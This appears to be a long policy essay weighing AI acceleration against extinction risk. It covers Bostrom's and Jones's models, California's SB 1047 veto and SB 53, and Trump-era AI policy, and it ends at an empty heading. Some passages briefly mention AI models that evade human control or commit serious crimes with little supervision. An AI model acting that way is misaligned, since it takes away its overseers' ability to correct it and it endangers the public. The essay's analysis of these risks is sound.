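Most people who die in a given year are old. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17 per cent in 1995. Extinction would kill people of all ages, who on average have about 40 years left. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, and the people it saved gained ten years each, the threshold for f = 1, measured in years of life, would fall from roughly 0.77 points to about 0.19. If AI also reversed ageing, anyone who died during the delay would lose centuries of life, but so would everyone who died in an extinction, and the threshold would return to roughly 0.77 points.

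Counting people who do not yet exist changes the answer far more. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay loses only a tiny fraction of all the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify waiting more than 10 million years. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in a billion.

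Few people value possible lives that highly. For those who do, the argument favors safety, and it supports delay only if delay makes the world safer. If delay raised the risk of catastrophe by one part in a billion, the same reasoning would be a case against it.

### When delay brings no safety

Delay could raise the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two kinds of danger. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down leaves it unchanged, because developers still take the same steps. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up every month. A state hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe in a year. A slowdown without extra safety research makes things worse, because people spend longer with models they cannot fully control.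 A slowdown helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make later models safer.

A rival who does not slow down also reduces q. Gan cites estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The early months of a pause could then improve safety, but after a year the danger would depend on how careful the rival was. A reckless rival could make q negative. The rival's progress also makes the pause less harmful, which accelerationists seldom mention. For example, a cancer drug that a Chinese laboratory discovers also saves American patients if they can get it.

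Agreed pauses avoid this problem if the parties keep to them. Opponents usually reply that each state would gain by cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a formal model of competition between superpowers in which this is not always true. If a state expects to lose more from an uncontrolled superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything) than it would gain from supremacy, a moratorium can be in its interest, though it would still need a way to check that its rival had stopped.

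### Jones on growth and extinction

Accelerationists also expect AI to make people richer, which the sum so far ignores. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed growth against extinction directly. In the simpler of two models, consumption per person grows at a rate g of 10 per cent for each year that society uses advanced AI, and each of those years brings a probability δ of extinction. After T years the world has survived with probability e^(−δT), and consumption is e^(gT) times as high. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

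δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. At some point it is best to stop.

When that point comes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists express as a number, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If δ is 1 per cent, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, which makes people 57 per cent richer at a 4 per cent risk. If δ is 2 per cent, the best plan is never to start, because 2 per cent times 6 is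 more than 10 per cent. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration.

In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
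|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Under the two more cautious assumptions, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, while doubling life expectancy justifies a large one. This is because the limit on how much wellbeing wealth can add does not apply to longer lives. The medical part of Andreessen's case is therefore stronger than the part about growth, though he gives growth much more space.

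The 29 per cent cutoff assumes that society either adopts AI or goes without it forever, so it does not justify going ahead at that level of risk. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. Tom Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in the code in August 2025, found cases in which a pause is best. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Many people would consider the first worse, and their cutoffs would be lower.

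Jones compares adopting AI with never having it, which also explains an odd result. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk to 91 per cent, because refusing AI would deny longer lives to every later generation. In *Astronomical Waste*, delay only postpones the benefits for later generations, so the same concern for the future leads to caution.

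### Bostrom's later paper

Twenty-three years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what is best for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but he assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years whenever the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

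Bostrom then considers what happens if society can wait while safety research lowers the risk. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it falls by half each year, the best wait is 2.6 years. With no progress on safety, immediate launch is best even at a 95 per cent risk, because people die during the wait and the risk does not fall. Very long waits are best only when the danger is extreme and research reduces it slowly. The results are also sensitive to other assumptions. In the eight-month example, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the wait to 2.6 years, but also assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good makes immediate launch best.

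Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by converting 40 remaining years of life into a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, the same at every age. Most people die late in life, and only 0.77 per cent of the world's population will die this year. Putting 0.77 per cent into his formula and changing nothing else lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. That is too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the lower rate is nearly right for a delay of a year or two.

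Bostrom's more detailed model favours a short pause just after a system capable of superintelligence exists. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can test the system itself. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months and 25 per cent for the year after that. A risk of 20 per cent would drop to about 14 per cent and then to 10.5 per cent, at which point launching is best. He summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could move the work to military projects or less cooperative states, or become a permanent ban. He finds it most attractive for the leading developer to pause by using up its own lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

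The two papers reach different conclusions because they count different people. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that anyone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the choice of question, arguing that people alive today care about future generations and that most would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own, but Häggström's point about preferences also counts against simply adding up deaths, which treats the end of humanity as no worse than 8.3 billion separate deaths.

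### The inputs in dispute

The accelerationist argument needs f, the share of deaths that AI would prevent, to be large, but the evidence suggests it would be small for some years. Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent nearly all deaths, doubts that systems just short of it would reduce them quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach the whole world. Existing medicine reaches people slowly too. According to INED, 25.9 of every 1,000 babies worldwide die before their first birthday, against 3.2 in Europe. With 132 million births a year, closing that gap would save about 3 million infants annually, nearly 5 per cent of all deaths, without any new discovery. An f near 1 also requires the kind of AI that safety advocates fear most. A month of testing before the release of an ordinary chatbot would delay much smaller benefits.

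Estimates of q differ even more. People who dismiss extinction put it at zero. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, and calculates that a safety-first plan could cut it to 8 per cent with no more than a year's delay. Under the plan, a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path late. Computing power quadruples each year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for that path instead of half, and can keep many of the rest on safety. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. A fall of 67 points is almost ninety times the threshold for f = 1. But the starting figures are the forecasters' judgments, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety a month of research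 produces.

Growth forecasts can be converted into the same units. By Jones's rule, at current American incomes, each extra percentage point of annual growth from AI justifies about 0.17 points of extinction risk for every year of use. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that generative AI would raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That is about 0.15 points a year, so the growth lost in a year's delay would justify a risk of only 0.025 points. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* suggested that growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible. After subtracting the usual 2 per cent, that growth would justify a risk of 1.3 to 3 points, more than the entire loss of life at f = 1. On Amodei's forecast, an accelerationist has a serious case against a delay that achieves little. But AI able to produce such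 growth would be far more capable than anything in the Penn Wharton estimate, and Jones thinks extinction is also most likely in that world. Anyone who relies on the high forecast therefore has to explain why q would still be small.

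## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

California came close to requiring safety precautions for frontier models in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. According to Fortune (2024), the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, leaving opponents three months to organise before the Assembly voted. Both houses approved the final text at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

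### What the final bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

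The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the plan with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72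 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

The legal standard was "reasonable care", the ordinary test for negligence, and the attorney general would enforce it in court. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could also award damages without a cap.

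SB 1047 would not have created a licensing system, because no official would have had to approve a model. It was still stricter than Biden's order, because a developer who found a dangerous ability would have had to address it before release, not just report it. It did not go as far as the strong form of precaution, because it would have required developers to take care without requiring them to prove their models safe.

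### The campaign and the August amendments

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, led the opposition. The firm used the website stopsb1047.com to warn that the bill would let China take the lead and to offer Californians a form letter to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Garry Tan's Y Combinator organised a protest letter that listed over 140 companies, ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported.

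In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) repeated Andreessen's 2023 arguments about China, existing criminal law and the burden of compliance on small firms. The firm also argued that governments should regulate products when they reach consumers, not research, and that a state law with nationwide effects would violate the Constitution. Its Little Tech Agenda, published the same summer, turned the defence of start-ups into a political programme.

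Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", referring to a clause that required them to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim false because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and a wrong prediction is not a lie. Andreessen Horowitz replied that executives would be swearing to guesses about vague risks and would list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. That is a fair criticism of the clause, but a much weaker one than Y Combinator's.

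Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. He removed the perjury clause and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. He also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and limited civil penalties to violations that led to harm or imminent danger. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

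The amendments did not win over the largest companies. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, had complained in June of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. OpenAI (2024) argued on 21 August that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the country against China. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected mainly to who would enforce the rules. Google and Microsoft also sent critical letters. Most large developers opposed the bill, as Andreessen did, although his theory of regulatory capture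 implies that they would welcome it. Anthropic became more favourable after the amendments, writing that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

Some opponents were not accelerationists. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in a letter that she supported regulating "demonstrable" risks such as discrimination and deepfakes but thought the science of testing was too young for a law about catastrophes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied that the legislature was considering about 30 other AI bills on those subjects, and that anyone who waited for settled standards would never legislate. Academics were also divided. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of machine learning, campaigned against the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, endorsed it.

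### Would it have punished start-ups?

Wiener said the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", but the text had no exemption for young companies. A startup that spent more than $100 million on one training run would have had the same duties as Google. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage startups routinely pass that figure, but its evidence was the amount that several of them had raised. A company that raises $100 million seldom spends it all on a single run.

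The firm also predicted that the thresholds would soon reach many more start-ups as computing improved. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but their makers had trained them from scratch, and that threshold applied only to people fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Cheaper computing would also have helped small firms, because the bill covered a training run of 10^26 operations only if it cost more than $100 million. The firm's prediction was more plausible for fine-tuning. The version it criticised set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so falling prices could eventually have brought in small companies, but the August amendment added a minimum.

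Most start-ups build on models that others have trained, so the bill would still have hurt them indirectly if it had led large companies to stop publishing those models.

### Would it have ended open-weight releases?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Lofgren feared that developers would stop publishing these models because the bill would make developers liable for what strangers did with them. She also thought no entrepreneur would build on a system its maker could switch off. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source software or AI, shared the bill's goals but worried about the same harm.

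Lofgren was mistaken about the bill's shutdown requirement. In the final text, it covered only models the developer controlled, not copies that others had downloaded.

Her point about liability was better. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that altered copies of their models did not cause critical harm, and to allow in their tests for people removing the safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. If a model could materially help someone make a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed, its developer might lawfully have sold access to it but could hardly have published it.

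The bill would therefore have stopped some open-weight releases, but only of very large models with dangerous abilities. Wiener noted in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations in training. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Uncertainty was a more immediate problem for a company like Meta, because a court would decide after a disaster whether the company had been careful enough. In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Ng said he "would have a hard time knowing" how to comply. Wiener pointed to federal guidance from July 2024, but it was only a draft and offered little assurance when damages had no limit. Lofgren could also cite a federal report from the same month that advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet.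 Accelerationists had a better case on open-weight models than on start-ups, though whether the bill went too far depends on how dangerous the models would have become.

### Newsom's reasons

Ng greeted the veto with "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. But in his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention start-ups, open-source models or China, the main themes of the campaign against the bill.

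Some of Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for the veto match techno-optimist arguments. He began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He called AI a technology "still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on evidence of what systems can do. This is a mild form of the argument that regulators know too little, which Lofgren and Meta had also made.

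Newsom's other reasons point towards more regulation. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz had made the opposite complaint, that the bill would cover too many developers. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This resembles the firm's wish to regulate products instead of research, but it leads to a different law. Rules based on use, like many of those in the EU's AI Act, can apply to a small company selling hiring software, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

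Neither objection is a strong reason for a veto. A general-purpose model that can help with a cyberattack can do so whatever its maker intended it for, so the setting where it is deployed is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but legislators could have addressed this by copying the lower threshold for biological models from Biden's order.

Newsom also rejected two positions that the bill's opponents held. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, which is roughly the precautionary principle as stated in the Rio Declaration. OpenAI wanted the matter left to the federal government, but Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

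Commercial interest and party politics may explain the veto as well as ideas do. The companies that opposed the bill are among the state's most valuable employers. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, some of whom urged Newsom to veto it. There is no public evidence of how much weight he gave any of them, but the law he signed next is some evidence of which parts of SB 1047 he could not accept.

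### SB 53, the law that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. In July 2025 Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around the group's report, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the final text of SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

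| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer must publish and follow its own |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
| Ability to shut down | Required | No rule |
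| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest civil penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also selects models by size and ignores how people use them, so Newsom's complaint about size was probably not decisive in his veto of SB 1047. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not let the state judge whether a developer has been careful enough. A company breaks the law by departing from its own safety plan, and it may loosen the plan if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Smaller developers need only publish basic facts about their models, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about risk and protect whistleblowers, and the $1 million penalty does not apply to them. SB 53 also removed the main objection about open weights,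 because it created no new liability for misuse by strangers.

Late in the process, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*, a record of the bill's successive versions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by technology companies. Legislators also limited the special protection for whistleblowers to employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have covered employees generally and some contractors and unpaid advisers. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt.

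Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. The company said that it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing while Washington looked for a consensus, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Meta called the new law a positive step. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that the law made some allowance for start-ups but still objected to rules on how companies develop AI.

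The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted comparable laws on safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Accelerationists in Washington have tried to override such laws. California took up audits again in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Nobody outside the state government can yet judge how well incident reporting works, because the reports are confidential and California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary until 2027.

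## Investors in the White House and the policy of 2025

Andreessen Horowitz entered electoral politics shortly before it began fighting SB 1047. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm with Marc Andreessen, announced that the firm would donate to "techno-optimist" candidates. By the end of January 2025 Donald Trump was president again, a former partner of the firm was advising him on AI, and another venture capitalist was leading AI policy at the White House. The investors' effect on policy is harder to establish, because Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order before the firm's founders endorsed him.

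### The Little Tech Agenda and the 2024 election

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out a political programme for the donations. They argued that regulatory capture by large firms makes productivity stagnate and incomes grow slowly, and turns politics into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Their firm would judge politicians only by their support for start-ups, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

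AI regulation is one of six complaints in the agenda and gets a single line. The others concern investigations of cryptocurrency firms, pressure on banks to drop unpopular start-ups, blocked acquisitions, federal purchasing that favours old suppliers, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold). The founders thought the tax would "absolutely kill" start-ups and the investors who fund them.

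Biden's AI order was an odd target for a campaign on behalf of small firms, because in it he told agencies to promote competition so that "small developers and entrepreneurs" could keep innovating, and to stop dominant firms from using their chips, cloud storage and data against rivals. The order's general reporting threshold, which did not apply to models trained mainly on biological data, was higher than any publicly released model had reached by July 2024. Explaining his alarm in December 2024, Andreessen said Biden officials had told him privately that spring that the government would let only a few large companies build advanced AI, though nothing in the order provided for that.

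On 16 July 2024, eleven days after the agenda appeared, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the candidates on cryptocurrency, AI and tax in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden*, and said they supported Trump. Each later gave $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting him. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Horowitz also promised money to Kamala Harris, a family friend, after she replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate.

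Tax and cryptocurrency probably mattered more than AI in Marc Andreessen's decision to support Trump. The New York Times reported that Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires moved him towards Trump, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that Andreessen's firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees by July 2024. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund, which spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in their primaries. Karpf dismisses the agenda as self-serving nonsense, but the founders' wish to avoid a tax does not show that their account of regulatory capture is wrong.

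Other technology investors also raised money for Trump. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held a fundraiser in San Francisco in June 2024 that reportedly brought in about $12 million. Elon Musk, the largest donor, spent over $250 million, but he had publicly supported the AI safety bill SB 1047 in August 2024.

Trump promised to cancel Biden's order before these donations were made, at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, where he linked it to censorship. The Republican Party repeated the promise in its platform of July 2024. It complained that the order "hinders AI Innovation", which is the accelerationist objection, and that it imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The party promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Trump kept the promise on his first day in office, in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's actions on subjects from climate to immigration.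 The AI order was the 59th item on the list, judging by its citation in Counsel Stack as section 2(ggg). Any Republican president would probably have cancelled it, and investors had more influence over what replaced it.

### The appointments

Trump chose David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks had been an early PayPal executive and had co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He was also one of the four hosts of All-In, a podcast on which investors discuss business and politics, and Trump had been a guest that June.

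Later that month Trump named Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as senior policy adviser on AI. He also nominated Michael Kratsios to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. Earlier he had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who also once employed Vice President JD Vance and funded much of Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. The Senate confirmed Kratsios 74 to 25, with many Democrats in favor. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had written against SB 1047, joined the same office and became the main staff drafter of the administration's AI plan, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

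These appointments did not get the investors everything they wanted. *The Little Tech Agenda* had called for more skilled immigration. In December 2024, some of Trump's best-known supporters attacked Krishnan when his support for lifting the per-country limits on green cards became widely known. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. The investors lost on immigration, where a large part of the Republican coalition opposed them, whereas almost nobody in it had opposed them on Biden's AI order.

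### Sacks's investments and the All-In podcast

Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they sell the holdings or obtain a waiver. In March 2025 the White House disclosed that Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold stakes in some AI companies, and White House lawyers issued waivers for what he kept. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, a broad category because most software companies now sell products they describe as AI.

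The All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress, hosted the July 2025 summit at which Trump launched his AI Action Plan. Sacks had signed the plan, so his podcast was helping present his work to the industry. The Times reported that All-In had asked sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had stopped the podcast from being the sole host.

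Sacks's spokeswoman replied that he had followed the rules, and that government ethics officials had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others. The White House defended him as an asset to the president's aim of American technological dominance. There is a good argument for bringing people like him into government. Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that agencies could use experts who would not give up their careers, and someone who has funded software companies knows things about them that a career official does not. This argument applies Hayek's point about scattered knowledge to hiring. It justifies asking investors for advice, but it is a weaker reason to let one of them lead the policy, since artists, teachers and security researchers also know things about AI and none of them had a comparable post.

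Sacks left the job on 26 March 2026, when he announced the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. The law limits such employees to 130 days, and Sacks had spread his out, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). Reporters asked how the days had been counted, since he had held the post for more than a year (one such article is reprinted in the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its members include Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, according to the newsletter Wyde, which also reported that the White House would not appoint a new czar. Sacks lost formal authority, because the council can only make recommendations, but he can now advise on technology in general.

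### Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan

Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) three days after cancelling Biden's order. The two-page order has a one-sentence policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It never uses the word "risk", and uses "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order. Biden had written that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and had counted safeguards as part of it. Andreessen had called in 2023 for Western AI to achieve "absolute global dominance", so the new wording is closer to his. But Trump had talked about "energy dominance" since his first term, and "human flourishing" was already in the Republican Party platform.

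Trump ordered the review of what agencies had done under Biden's order and gave Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the resulting document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which recommends more than 90 actions.

Four of Andreessen's arguments appear in the first three pages of America's AI Action Plan. The plan makes the growth argument at full strength, promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". It describes a race for global dominance. It makes the argument about regulatory capture by quoting Vance's remark in Paris that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". It also calls AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", a short version of the claim that officials do not yet know enough to write rules.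 Later it recommends a "try-first" culture in American industry, which is close to permissionless innovation.

The language in later statements was stronger. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry", although Biden's order gave no official the power to block a model. The next month, Bove (2026) reported Sacks's warning about public pessimism in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. Andreessen made the same complaint in his manifesto, describing a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

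The manifesto and the Action Plan differ most over risk. Andreessen listed "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names used by a campaign he opposed, as quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. The Action Plan's signatories call for "constant vigilance" against theft, misuse and "emerging and unforeseen risks". They also keep the government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework but would remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

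| | Biden's order, 2023 | Andreessen's manifesto, 2023 | Order 14179, January 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Gain the benefits of AI and reduce its risks | Abundance through technology and markets | "Global AI dominance" | Win the race for global dominance |
| Dangers named | Bias, fraud, job losses, weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade human control | Stagnation, precaution, regulation | Barriers to innovation, ideological bias | Regulation, Chinese influence, ideological bias, weapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes |
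| Duties for companies | Report large training runs, security measures and test results | None | None | Unbiased models for federal contracts; customer checks by DNA suppliers to federally funded laboratories |

Biden's reporting requirement was the main duty that companies lost. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but never finished it. The Action Plan went further and told officials to look for AI cases that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, should not have brought. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The cancellation was a direct result of the argument that the law should punish the person who commits a fraud and not the maker of the tool.

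The new duty on bias had a different source, a long-standing Republican complaint, though Andreessen had also warned in 2023 about people who wanted to control what AI could say. Few of the organisations that had advised the White House gave the subject priority, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals. The Action Plan recommended that federal agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order to that effect on the day of the launch. The rule requires officials to judge whether a model's answers are objective, which is harder than checking whether a company has published its test results. Doubts about whether regulators know enough to judge safety therefore apply to this rule too.

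Both parties supported much of the rest. A House task force led by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Ted Lieu, had made 89 recommendations in December 2024. Many of them match the Action Plan, including more computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better evaluations, as the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) notes. Biden had also signed an order on AI infrastructure in his last week as president. Trump left it in force for six months, then replaced it on the day of the plan's launch with an order to speed up permits for data centres.

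### The safety measures that survived

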